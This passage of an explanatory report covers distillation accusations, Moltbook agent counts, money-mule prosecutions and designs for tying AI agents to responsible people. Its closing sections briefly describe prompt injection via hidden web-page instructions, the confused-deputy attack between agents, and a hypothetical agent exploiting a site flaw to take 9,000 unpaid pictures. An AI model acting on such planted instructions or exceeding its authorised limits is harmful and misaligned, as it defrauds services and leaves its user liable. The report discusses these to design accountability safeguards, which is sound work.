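| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types, which hid the coordination | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Metadata, infrastructure and a match with MiniMax's public product plans |

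Metadata here means the information that accompanies a request's text. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The network also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so linking its accounts would identify the reseller but not the customer behind any particular request. Anthropic therefore needed the metadata as well as the patterns that linked the accounts.

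Anthropic was the accuser and the alleged victim, and it held the data. It also competes with the three companies, and in the same announcement it used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It described its evidence but did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check whether the metadata matches staff profiles the way they could check the German wiki's logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* repeats the accusation without a reply from any of the three companies.

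The accusation is still plausible. Someone could have faked the metadata to frame Moonshot, but they would have had to pay for or steal 3.4 million exchanges. The match with MiniMax's product plans is harder to weigh, because Anthropic didn't say how close it was. The rapid move to a new Claude model shows only that somebody wanted the latest version, which many ordinary customers would also want.

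Shared infrastructure can also make unrelated people look connected. The personal agent on the telecom carrier's sites seems to have run on one company's fleet of browsers, but it was presumably working for many customers. A rule that attributed every account using that fleet to one hidden operator would have grouped all those customers together.

### 1.5 million agents on Moltbook

In January 2026 a discussion site for AI agents called Moltbook opened, and it soon claimed to have 1.5 million of them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers found the site's database exposed and counted only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple loop. People could also pose as agents and post, and Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying the site had no way to tell the difference.

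The 17,000 figure is a better estimate of the number of operators, but it is also a count of accounts, not people. One person may have opened several owner accounts, or several people may have shared one. A platform that banned the worst 88 agents might have stopped anywhere from one operator to 88.

Many of the registered agents also did very little. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found posts or comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days, and used their timing to estimate how many were acting without a person prompting them. Most of them ran on software that woke them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts five times in an hour and then stays silent for a week scores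 well above 1.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li took the low scores as a sign of autonomy and the high scores as a sign of human influence. However, regular timing shows only that the posts follow a schedule. A person could put a simple script on a timer, and an autonomous agent that responds to events could post irregularly.

Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which fits with people paying attention to them. But Li also reports a rise in agents with regular timing over the first few days, and says this happened because they needed no manual reconnection and came back before the human operators. The two explanations can't both be right, so the 15.3% is a rough estimate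 at best.

Timing was more useful for linking accounts. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's analysis, nearly all of them on February 5. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, a median of 12 seconds apart. The four probably had a common controller. Separate scripts watching the same feed might sometimes comment at nearly the same time, but they would be less likely to be active almost entirely on the same day.

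The language of the comments pointed the other way, because each account's comments were more varied than a typical agent's and the four accounts did not closely resemble one another. Li acknowledges that this could mean several operators, or one who deliberately varied the text. An operator can use an AI model to vary text with little effort, so differences in wording are weak evidence that accounts belong to different people.

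## What has prosecuting account lenders and brokers achieved?

A platform that has linked several accounts to one hidden operator may still know only the account holders' names. Police investigating money mules often start with the same information, and for years they have arrested the people they could find. There are good records of the arrests, but much less evidence on whether fewer people now lend their accounts.

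### Europe's mule operations

Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates the European Money Mule Action (EMMA), a joint operation with banks and police forces in Europe and beyond. Banks report suspicious activity to their national police, who can also ask banks to check their records for possible mules. Europol looks for connections between cases in different countries, and each police force decides what to do about its own suspects.

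The figures below for 2021 and 2022 come from Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021) and *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022). Those for 2020 and 2023 come from the European Banking Federation's *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown* (2020) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

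| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Recruiters per 100 mules | Arrests | Banks and financial institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,031 | 227 | 5.6 | 422 | More than 500 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1.8 | 1,803 | About 400 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2.5 | 2,469 | About 1,800 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 4.4 | 1,013 | About 2,822 |

Comparable totals for later years do not seem to be public.

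Over the four years, police identified about 34 mules for every recruiter. A typical recruiter may direct dozens of people, or police may seldom have found recruiters because they rarely appear in bank records. The ratio also doesn't show what share of recruiters police caught, because nobody knows how many there are.

The number of mules identified is just as hard to interpret. Police identified more than four times as many in 2021 as in 2020, though slightly fewer banks took part. In 2022, more than four times as many banks took part as in 2021, but police identified fewer than half as many mules. Changes this large probably reflect how each operation worked more than how many people were acting as mules.

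None of the four announcements gives the number of convictions. The 2023 headline mentions jail time for 1,013 mules, but the text reports only arrests. The most direct benefit is the money the operations stopped from moving on, which Europol puts at €67.5 million in 2021 and €17.5 million in 2022.

### What Singapore expects a lender to notice

Singapore has changed its laws several times to make lenders easier to prosecute. Under the old law, prosecutors had to prove that a mule knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money was linked to crime. Police investigated more than 19,000 mules from 2020 to 2022, most of whom said they hadn't known. Prosecutors brought cases against fewer than 250, according to *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills* (Teo, 2023), a government minister's speech introducing the changes. After one wave of phishing against OCBC bank customers, police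 identified more than 120 suspected mules, but prosecutors could charge only nine with mule offences.

In *On the Computer Misuse Act* (Lim, 2023), the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked whether difficulty in proving intent explained all of the remaining 98.7% of cases. Teo gave no breakdown in the closing speech. Some of the people in those cases may have been innocent, and others may have escaped prosecution for unrelated reasons.

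The new offences took effect in February 2024. Several cover Singpass, the national login that people use to prove who they are online, including when they open a bank account. Similar offences for SIM cards followed in January 2025.

| Offence | What the lender knew or did | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing laundering | Knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money came from crime | 10 years |
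| Rash laundering | Had suspicions and went ahead without checking | 5 years |
| Negligent laundering | Went ahead despite warning signs that an ordinary person would notice | 3 years |
| Helping someone keep criminal proceeds | For example, let someone else run a payment account without taking reasonable steps to find out why | 3 years |
| Handing over a Singpass login | Knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that someone would use it for crime | 3 years |
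| Supplying a SIM card | Knowingly provided a fraudulently registered card for gain | 3 years |

The offences of rashness and negligence let prosecutors rely on facts they can document. Teo gave the example of a man who answers an advertisement, gives a stranger his online banking login for S$800 and says he suspected nothing. His account then receives about S$20,000 from a love scam victim. Under the old standard, the case could depend on whether a court believed him. To prove negligence, prosecutors can point to the advertisement, the easy money and the stranger, and argue that an ordinary person would have seen the danger.

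Section 55A of the country's main anti-laundering law, which covers helping someone keep criminal proceeds, goes further because prosecutors do not have to prove what the lender was thinking. They can show, for instance, that she let somebody else control her account and made no reasonable effort to find out why. She then has a defence if she can prove that she did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the money was criminal.

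The woman in the headphone example would find that difficult. Teo said in the closing speech that a lender should ask, among other things, why the other person can't use their own account. The operator's excuse that he couldn't get one was a warning sign.

In 2024, though, these offences would not have covered her marketplace login, because they concerned payment accounts, Singpass and criminal money. Tabla's *New anti-scam laws target Carousell, TikTok account mules* explains that police had no offence to use against people who supplied accounts on services such as WhatsApp, Telegram or the marketplace Carousell for use in scams. On September 9, 2026, Singapore's parliament passed a law to close that gap. *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026) reports that the law makes it an offence to provide personal details to create such accounts, and to supply or buy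 the accounts for crime.

That law covers the conduct most similar to lending an account to an agent operator. It does not need to mention AI, because the offence is supplying the account, whoever or whatever logs in. The law is too new for there to be evidence of deterrence.

Brokers face separate charges. Since 2024, anyone who buys or trades other people's Singpass logins without a legitimate purpose can go to prison for up to three years, or five for a repeat offence.

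### Prison, restrictions and caning

Singapore's sentencing guidelines from August 2024 recommended substantial prison terms for scam-related offences. Prosecutors had charged more than 230 mules under them by March 2025, and every adult received at least six months in prison, according to The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines*. One was a 23-year-old man who gave a stranger control of his bank account for S$900 (about US$670). He then answered a Telegram advertisement offering S$1,500 for an account and opened four more at different banks. He received S$5,200 in all, and criminals moved about S$487,000 through the five accounts. The court sentenced him to 19 months and two weeks in prison and fined him S$5,200.

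Some people kept lending after police had found them. Singapore Police Force's *Restricting Access To Facilities For Scam Mules* (2025) reports that nearly 15% of the phone subscribers who let scammers use their lines in 2025 were repeat offenders. Some applied for new lines and sold them while still under investigation.

In October 2025, police gained the power to have such people cut off from online banking, card payments and cash machines, and barred from taking out new mobile lines. From July 2026, the restrictions also covered using Singpass to sign up for a bank account or phone line, or to register a company. They can apply to anyone the authorities have warned, fined, prosecuted or convicted for a mule offence, and to suspects police consider likely to continue. Police set the length and severity of the restrictions case by case, taking basic needs into account, and also handle appeals.

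A restriction can work even on people who aren't deterred by the threat of prison, because it makes the next account harder to open. It also affects people who haven't been convicted. Shutting down agents raises the same question of how to treat innocent people who lose access to their accounts.

Caning became a penalty for scam offences in Singapore on December 30, 2025. Scammers, and people who belong to or recruit for scam syndicates, face a mandatory six to 24 strokes. Courts can order up to 12 strokes for mules, including people who give away bank accounts, SIM cards or Singpass logins, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025).

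The first money mule sentenced to caning had carried cash for scammers without lending anyone an account. Singapore Police Force's *First Money Mule To Be Caned For Involvement In Investment Scam* (2026) describes a 23-year-old Malaysian, recruited over Telegram, who collected about S$8,200 from an elderly victim and gave it to a man he didn't know. On April 29, 2026, a court sentenced him to seven months in prison and one stroke of the cane. Offenders sentenced to caning by the end of June received one to three strokes and an average of 26 months in prison.

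### Should the law punish people who did not understand?

Lower fault standards help prosecutors convict people who lie about what they knew, but they can also catch people who did not understand. Lim told parliament about a resident whose bank account police had frozen over suspicious transfers. The woman could not coherently explain what had happened, and seemed to Lim easily confused and cognitively impaired. Lim was concerned that a lender is expected under section 55A to have made a reasoned judgement about the transaction.

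Teo replied that the government did not intend to punish people who had genuinely been tricked, or who had trusted a relative or friend with a login and been betrayed. Police would consider a suspect's mental capacity, and prosecutors could decide not to bring a case even with enough evidence. She also said that the prosecution still had to prove its overall case beyond reasonable doubt. These protections are real, but several depend on officials using their discretion well. People may also struggle to know in advance what the law requires of them. When a member of parliament asked for a list of the "reasonable steps" a lender should take, Sim (2025), in *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill*, answered that an exhaustive list would not be practical.

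Another member, Cai Yinzhou, pointed out that mules often come from vulnerable backgrounds and act out of financial hardship. Sim Ann, speaking for the home affairs ministry, answered that hardship could not justify helping a scam, because the victims can suffer permanent harm. That is a fair answer about blame, but it does not settle whether the threat of a longer sentence will deter people like the former mules Adam, who was desperate for money, and Simon, who gave little thought to the consequences.

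Some account holders have even less choice. The European Banking Federation describes criminals who force refugees from Ukraine to open accounts, and others who pose as bank officials and visit elderly people at home to copy their documents and signatures. A law based only on whose account received the money would treat these people the same as the 23-year-old who sold five accounts.

Harsh penalties could also make tracing harder. A lender who expects prison has a reason to delete any messages that lead to the recruiter or operator. Teo said that scammers had taught some Singpass users how to lie to the police. One member proposed that people who quickly report what happened should face no criminal liability. Teo would promise only that the authorities would take prompt reporting into account. A clearer promise might let some careless lenders escape punishment, but that could be worthwhile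 if their evidence led to the person running dozens of accounts.

### The Americans who helped North Korean workers

The closest precedent for renting out a whole working identity comes from North Korea. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs at American companies, although sanctions forbid the companies from hiring them. To get around the sanctions, a worker needs an American's name and documents, a US address where the employer can send a laptop, and somewhere to receive the salary. A helper in the United States keeps the laptop running at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees a company laptop on an American internet connection. Prosecutors call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

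An agent could control such a laptop in much the same way. The device and network checks described in the last section would then reveal little, because the device and network would stay the same when the agent took over.

US courts have sentenced several of the people who supplied parts of this arrangement.

| Person | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang | Managed a network of American helpers and their laptop farms | 108 months |
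| Christina Chapman | Ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona | 102 months |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted laptops for Kejia Wang's network | 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Supplied identities to overseas workers | 60 months |
| Erick Prince | Placed overseas workers with US companies through his own firm | 18 months |

According to the US Justice Department, Chapman's operation used 68 stolen identities and placed workers at 309 American companies, so most of the people whose names the workers used were victims of identity theft. Three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 more closely resemble account lenders, because they let overseas workers use their own identities. One, a serving soldier, received more than $51,000, and the other two received less than $5,000 each. Two of the three took drug tests for the workers. An employer that asks to see an employee in person after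 noticing suspicious activity could therefore meet the real holder of the identity and still be wrong about who does the work.

Prosecutors alleged that Didenko, a broker, managed as many as 871 identities, and that one of his customers asked to have a laptop moved from a laptop farm he worked with to Chapman's. A broker's records can therefore connect cases that would otherwise look separate, and the customers' names may help investigators more than another lender's confession.

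Even so, Didenko received a much shorter sentence than Chapman. The sentences also reflect different charges, losses, plea agreements and personal histories, and five cases are too few to separate these influences. The difference therefore doesn't show that American courts consider brokers less harmful.

The prosecutions closed laptop farms that served many workers at once, but most of the workers were abroad and could look for new helpers. We cannot tell from the court sentences how many found one, or how quickly. An agent operator could also look for a new helper after police arrest the person whose identity the operator borrowed.

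### Are there fewer lenders now?

No published evaluation seems to have isolated the effect of prosecution on how many people lend their accounts. In November 2025, Sim told parliament that her ministry had needed time to examine the deterrent effect of the new laundering, Singpass and SIM card offences before proposing caning, but she did not say what it had found.

Singapore's figures suggest that prosecution has become more common. From 2020 to 2022, the cases that reached court amounted to about 1.3% of the mules police investigated. In the first half of 2025, police investigated more than 3,500 suspected mules and scammers, and over 500 people, or about 14%, faced charges. A year later the share was about 16%, based on totals in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The later figures include scammers as well as mules, which may explain part of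 the rise, but the rise is large enough to suggest that the new offences helped prosecutors bring cases. In 2023, though, Teo said the goal was to have far fewer mules, not more prosecutions.

Scams have also become less common there, but the timing gives caning little of the credit.

| Period | Scam cases in Singapore | Change on a year earlier | Measures that had just begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 26,563 | Up 16.2% | Rash, negligent and Singpass offences |
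| January–June 2025 | 19,644 | Down 26.0% | SIM card offences; sentencing guidelines the previous August |
| January–June 2026 | 16,821 | Down 14.4% | Caning and service restrictions |

The larger fall came before caning or the restrictions existed. Cases fell by 27.6% in 2025, according to Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The earlier offences could have contributed, perhaps after a delay while people learned about them. But during the same period the authorities also ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, limited how many SIM cards one person could hold, and blocked tens of thousands of phone lines and malicious websites.

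Police investigated roughly 18 suspected mules and scammers per 100 scam cases in the first half of 2025 and 17 in the first half of 2026. The rate hardly changed, whereas it might have fallen if lenders had become scarce. This is a crude test, because a shortage of mules might prevent some scams altogether, reducing the number of cases as well as the number of suspects. The number of people police investigate also depends on how many officers they assign.

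Cases of online shopping scams, by contrast, rose by 19.3% in the first half of 2026, and scams that began on Carousell rose by 17.1%. More than half of the increase in online shopping scams involved Pokémon cards, which suggests that a collecting craze caused much of it. Supplying a Carousell account for a scam was not yet an offence, but the increase doesn't by itself show that criminals had moved to accounts the law didn't cover.

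The UK's numbers are also hard to interpret. More than 225,000 people were on record as money mules in 2024, 23% more than the year before. If that rise reflects more muling, account closures and the risk of prosecution did not prevent it. But better detection by banks can also raise the count, even if the real number of mules is falling. Better labelling may also explain part of the later rise that Cifas reported.

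Prices might be a better measure of deterrence than counts. If prosecution makes people less willing to lend their accounts, brokers should have to offer them more. The two offers to the 23-year-old in Singapore, S$900 and then S$1,500, are too few to show a trend. Cambridge's index already tracks the price of phone verification, and researchers could do the same for rented bank, seller and freelance accounts. They would also need to record how many accounts were on offer, because more customers, including people who run AI agents, would push prices up too.

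## How would an agent's identity be tied to a responsible person?

Police can charge someone who lends out her account because a bank, phone company or login service recorded her name when she signed up. For most AI agents, nobody keeps a similar record of who is responsible. Several groups have proposed ways to create one before anything goes wrong. They disagree mainly about who should hold it.

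### From an identifier to an off switch

Tying an agent to a responsible person starts with an agent identifier, a verifiable label for a particular agent or running copy of one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets an operator stop one program without affecting the others. The label has to distinguish between running copies because two copies of the same agent may work for different people. Existing labels identify agents poorly. An access key usually works at only one service, so it can't link an agent's actions across several, and unrelated people can share an IP address.

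Identity binding provides the link to a person that an identifier alone lacks. Someone checks a person's identity, then connects it to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates. A passer-by who notes down a plate doesn't learn the driver's name, but the police can look it up. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity behind an agent and release it only when there was good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

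A delegated credential is a limited, expiring permission that shows who authorised an agent and for what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes one that contains the agent's identifier, its permissions, information about the user and cryptographic signatures. A service could use this credential to check that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific person, and that this person gave the necessary permission. The credential would build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons.

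Without such a credential, a customer might paste her card number into a chat and tell the agent to spend no more than $300 on a flight. That limit holds only if the agent follows the instruction, and a malicious web page might trick it into ignoring the limit. If the booking site had received a credential with a $300 limit, it could refuse a $400 fare even if the agent requested it.

Signed requests let the service check who is using the credential. The agent signs each message with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it. The scanner that copied the names of 32 AI bots would have failed this check, but someone who stole an agent's private key would pass it.

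The service then needs to log these requests. Many services currently record an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that each access token name both the agent and the person who authorized it.

Finally, someone has to be able to revoke the credential before it expires. This is simple if the service checks with the issuer on every request. It is much harder when an agent has passed part of its authority to other agents, because some credentials allow this without contacting the issuer. South describes cancelling these delegated credentials as a largely unsolved problem. One stopgap is to limit how many times a credential can be used, for example to five operations, which limits the damage if the cancellation arrives late.

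When an agent works for several people at once, it shouldn't necessarily stop because one of them cancels their authorisation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that removes one person's link to a shared agent but keeps the agent available while somebody else's authorisation remains valid.

### Buying one photograph

For example, a café owner might ask her agent to license a photograph for her menu by Friday for no more than $50. She has an account with a login company that has checked her passport. The company issues this running copy of the agent a credential that allows one purchase of up to $50 from a picture library and expires at midnight on Friday.

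She also signs her instruction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of the systems South describes, this signed record is called an "intent mandate". The agent finds a suitable photograph for $38 and shows it to her. Her approval creates a second signed record, a "cart mandate", for that photograph at that price. If she had approved the purchase in advance, the agent could have created the second record itself, provided the purchase met her conditions exactly.

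The agent then sends the picture library a signed request and the credential. The library checks the signature, the expiry date and the price, and asks the login company whether it has cancelled the credential. The library then takes the payment and sends the file. Because it delivers online and a separate company handles the card, the library may never learn the café owner's name.

Now suppose the agent finds a flaw in the site and downloads another 9,000 pictures without paying.

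| Party | What it knows during the purchase | What a court could later obtain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture library | That an agent is buying, who vouches for it, and its limits | The credential, the signed requests and a record of the downloads |
| Login company | The café owner's identity, the agent's identifier and its permissions | Her name, and the time of any cancellation |
| Company that runs the agent | Her instructions and the agent's steps | Both, if the company kept them |
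| Payment company | Her card and the $38 charge | The name on the card |

A court could trace the downloads to the café owner by ordering the library and then the login company to hand over their records. It could also see that she had authorised only one picture. A later section discusses who should pay for the other 9,000.

This works only if the companies use compatible credentials, keep their logs and answer to a court that can compel them. The login account must also belong to the person the agent really works for, not to another person who lent out their account.

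### When the agent has its owner's password

If the café owner had given the agent her password, the library's log would show her downloading 9,001 pictures. She could say the agent did it, but the library couldn't check. She could also download them herself and blame the agent.

South calls it impersonation when an agent logs in with the user's password, because the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. The password also has no $50 limit and doesn't expire on Friday. To stop the agent, the café owner would have to change the password, which would also lock out any employee who uses the account. In delegation, the agent instead shows that it is an agent and proves what the user allowed.

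An agent can impersonate its user without being told her password. Perplexity's Assistant, for example, worked inside accounts that customers had already logged into in their browsers. Such an agent clicks the same buttons as a person, so it bypasses the permission checks that services apply to software that connects to them directly.

Organisations have a similar problem with their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases where investigators know which agent was at fault but can't connect it to an accountable person. Shared credentials are one cause. If five people in an accounts department use the same login for an agent that pays a false invoice, the log may not show whose request it was following. The same can happen when an agent serves several people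 without recording whose task it is working on, or when nobody linked its identifier to an owner.

The institute recommends giving every agent a named owner and its own permissions, and never letting it use its owner's credentials or shared ones. It says mature standards already make this possible. An employer can tell its staff to set up their agents this way, but a marketplace has far less control over how strangers run theirs.

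### Who issues, unmasks and revokes

The main designs give these powers to different parties.

| Design | Who issues the identity or credential | Who can connect it to a person | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' agent infrastructure | Left open; platforms and login services are candidates | Possibly an intermediary, when an authorised party asks | Left open |
| South and colleagues' authenticated delegation | The user, through a login provider | The login provider, and the service if the credential includes her details | The user or login provider, with difficulty once agents have passed authority on |
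| Signed web traffic | The company that runs the agent | That company, if it knows its customer | That company; a website can also refuse its agents |
| Decentralised identifiers | The owner creates the identifier; others issue credentials for it | Whoever checked the owner's identity | The credential's issuer, through a shared registry |
| China's split-knowledge design | A state registry, after a separate ministry checks the person | A legal authority that compels both bodies | The registry, at the formal request of a government agency |

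Signed web traffic does the least of these methods to tie an agent to a person, but it is already in use. The leading proposal, Web Bot Auth, lets a website verify which company's agent platform sent a request. It doesn't identify the customer or show what she allowed the agent to do, so a website with a complaint would still have to ask the platform. That may be enough if a well-known company runs the platform and keeps good records. If an operator runs his own agent and signs with his own key, the signature shows only that the same key signed each request.

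Anyone can create a decentralised identifier from a public key, without a central issuer. A shared registry, often a blockchain, lists the keys and any cancelled credentials. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that this suits agents, which people can copy or retire within moments across platforms that don't trust one another. They worry about one person running a swarm of false identities, an operator who secretly swaps an agent's model, an owner who denies responsibility, and an agent that exceeds its permissions. Their design therefore adds a fingerprint of the model, a check on how the agent behaves, and a time-limited delegation from a human.

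The link to a responsible person comes mainly from the delegation. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at almost no cost, so an identifier alone is little better than a new email address as evidence of who is responsible. Someone still has to verify the human's identity. The behaviour check may also be less reliable than Ramil and colleagues hope, since the classifiers described earlier struggled with unfamiliar models and scaffolding.

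### China's split between names and agents

The Chinese system divides the identifying information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, already runs a national service that checks people's identities online. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, keeps the registry of agents. He and colleagues describe the process as follows.

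1. A person opens the Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's service for an identity check that includes a face scan. The ministry returns a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. It gives every other service a different number for the same person.
2. The Center issues the person a digital identifier. They need to do this only once, however many agents they have.
3. The person installs the Center's connector software alongside the agent. The agent has a pair of keys, and the Center registers the public one and issues a credential that links it to the person's identifier.
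4. When the agent contacts a service that demands accountability, it creates a fresh proof from this credential. The service learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who, and keeps the proof.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

Matching an agent to a name therefore requires records from both the ministry, which knows the names, and the Center, which knows the agents. A thief or a curious employee with access to only one database could not make the match. In the photograph example, the picture library would have no name to leak or sell. Companies register agents through a similar process, with the national business register in place of the ministry.

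The separation between the two bodies is organisational, and He and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Both bodies belong to the same state, and Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. The rules require a valid legal order, but no technical control would stop an improper request that came with the right authorisation. Each body can log its own step, but nobody can combine the two logs to review a complete trace, and nobody notifies the person being traced.

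Helper agents that share a connector with their parent also share its keys, so investigators can trace an action to the group but not to the copy that acted. If an agent does harm without using a signed request, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

In July 2026, He and colleagues described the system as built and in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. Their paper contains no figures on use, misuse or tracing. They promise to report these later where government rules allow, and point out that a count of zero traces could mean the system deters misuse or just that few people use it. They also have a stake in its success, because they work for organisations involved in it and the lead author's company owns part of the joint venture that operates it.

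The paper recommends an independent oversight body, expiry dates on tracing powers and published statistics, but these safeguards are only proposals so far. The Center can already block a person's agents without learning their name, but the paper doesn't specify which agencies may request a block, whether it also cancels existing credentials, or how someone could appeal.

### Should every agent lead to a named person?

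Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage the expression of new ideas. Suppose a nurse wants to use an agent to send a journalist evidence of poor care at her hospital. If the law required every agent to have a traceable owner, she might decide the risk was too great, even if the journalist never learned her name. A breach at the body that holds the identities could expose many people at once. South adds that records kept for accountability could also help someone track a person across services.

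The designs mainly rely on letting an agent prove something about its owner without revealing who she is. With selective disclosure, for instance, it could prove only that it has permission to read a medical file. The Chinese design likewise shows that a verified person exists without naming them.

This is a good answer to fears that companies will misuse people's names, because the companies don't have them. But it is incomplete because each agent in the Chinese system has a public identifier that stays the same everywhere. Services could use it to pool their records of what the agent did, and if the agent books appointments for one household, those records will soon reveal which household it is. The Center can also link all of one person's agents to each other, though not to a name.

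The design offers much weaker protection against the state. He and colleagues say a country should use it only if businesses threaten its citizens' privacy more than the government does, and if courts effectively limit tracing. They don't say whether China meets those conditions.

Alternatively, a cryptographic scheme could divide the power to identify the responsible person among, say, five organisations and require at least three to cooperate. Two of them could not identify anyone, even under a court order. He and colleagues concede that this resists abuse better than their own design. But the organisations would have to manage their keys for years, a legitimate trace would fail if too few responded, and the same government might appoint all five.

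The European Union's digital identity wallet instead lets users decide what to disclose. That protects the nurse better, but an operator who has committed fraud can also choose to disclose nothing. He and colleagues argue that the wallet's current formats also have a privacy weakness, because a credential carries the same signature from its issuer each time someone presents it. If the issuer saw a presentation, it could recognise the signature and work out who the user was.

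A voluntary scheme can also become hard to avoid. When He and colleagues wrote, no Chinese law required people to register their agents, but services could refuse unregistered ones, and the pressure to register would grow as more services did so. South foresees a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Anyone the face scan fails to recognise might end up in the lower tier.

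The case for binding is strongest where an agent can spend money or make contracts, since victims may need someone to sue. It is weaker for an agent that reads public pages or posts an opinion. Chan and colleagues accept that binding won't suit every use, and He and colleagues limit their argument to actions with legal consequences. A rule that covered all agents would reduce the nurse's privacy to prevent frauds that mostly involve other uses of agents.

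The Chinese design also has a drawback for victims. The picture library couldn't find out for itself who had taken its 9,000 pictures and would have to persuade the authorities to act. If the library were in Germany, it would also need help from abroad, and He and colleagues know of no agreement between countries to recognise each other's agent identities. They argue that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards.

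### What the standards cover so far

The tools work best within a single organisation, where one IT department can issue an agent's credentials, set its permissions and switch it off. Microsoft and Okta, among others, sell products for this. South warned in October 2025 that these products worked poorly with one another, and that existing standards had serious gaps when an agent worked across organisations or handed work to another agent.

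Signed requests are further along. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has standardised the underlying signature method. ChatGPT Agent uses it to sign requests, and the web security company Cloudflare checks such signatures for websites. Web Bot Auth, which would give agents a common way to use the method, was still an IETF proposal when South wrote. Rules for agents that act on a user's behalf, and for the records that organisations keep about their agents, were also still IETF proposals.

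The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol that supports revocation by letting one service warn others almost immediately that a credential is no longer safe. It helps only if the other services have adopted it and act on the warning.

By mid-2026, governments had mostly set out aims. The US standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents that year, and its cybersecurity centre is studying how ordinary methods of identifying users and controlling access should apply to them. Singapore's framework for AI agents asks organisations to extend identity management to agents so they can track each agent and establish who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and capabilities, and a national committee is drafting standards for agent identity codes.

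### Genuine credentials in an attack

The evidence that these schemes can withstand attackers is mostly theoretical. Ramil and colleagues prove three theorems about detecting a changed agent, resisting false identities and enforcing time limits. The proofs hold only if their assumptions do, and they don't cover threats such as stolen employee credentials. The paper by He and colleagues lists the expected attackers but reports no results from real use.

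An agent's credential could have perfect cryptography and still mean little if the issuer was careless or wanted to sign up as many customers as possible. Chan and colleagues point to the earlier case of TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

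Some systems issue credentials without checking identity. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, used a registration method that let any program obtain credentials automatically. South points out that this produced large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. Each client had an identifier, but an investigator would have had nobody to contact.

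Attackers may also get an agent with valid credentials to act for them. In the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks permission for an action sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent carries it out. *Risks and Controls* notes that language models are especially prone to this because they tend to trust the instructions they receive. If the request were for a payment, the log would show an authorised agent making an authorised payment. The institute recommends narrowing an agent's permissions each time it hands over a task and, before every sensitive action, checking that the person the agent works for has approved it.

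Instructions hidden in a web page could do similar damage. If hidden instructions on the picture library's site led the café owner's agent to choose a $49 photograph she didn't want, the purchase would still fall within her limit, and the agent's signature would be genuine. She might notice when the agent asked her to approve it. But South expects people with many agents to receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. An agent that manages an advertising budget, for example, could make hundreds of changes within seconds.

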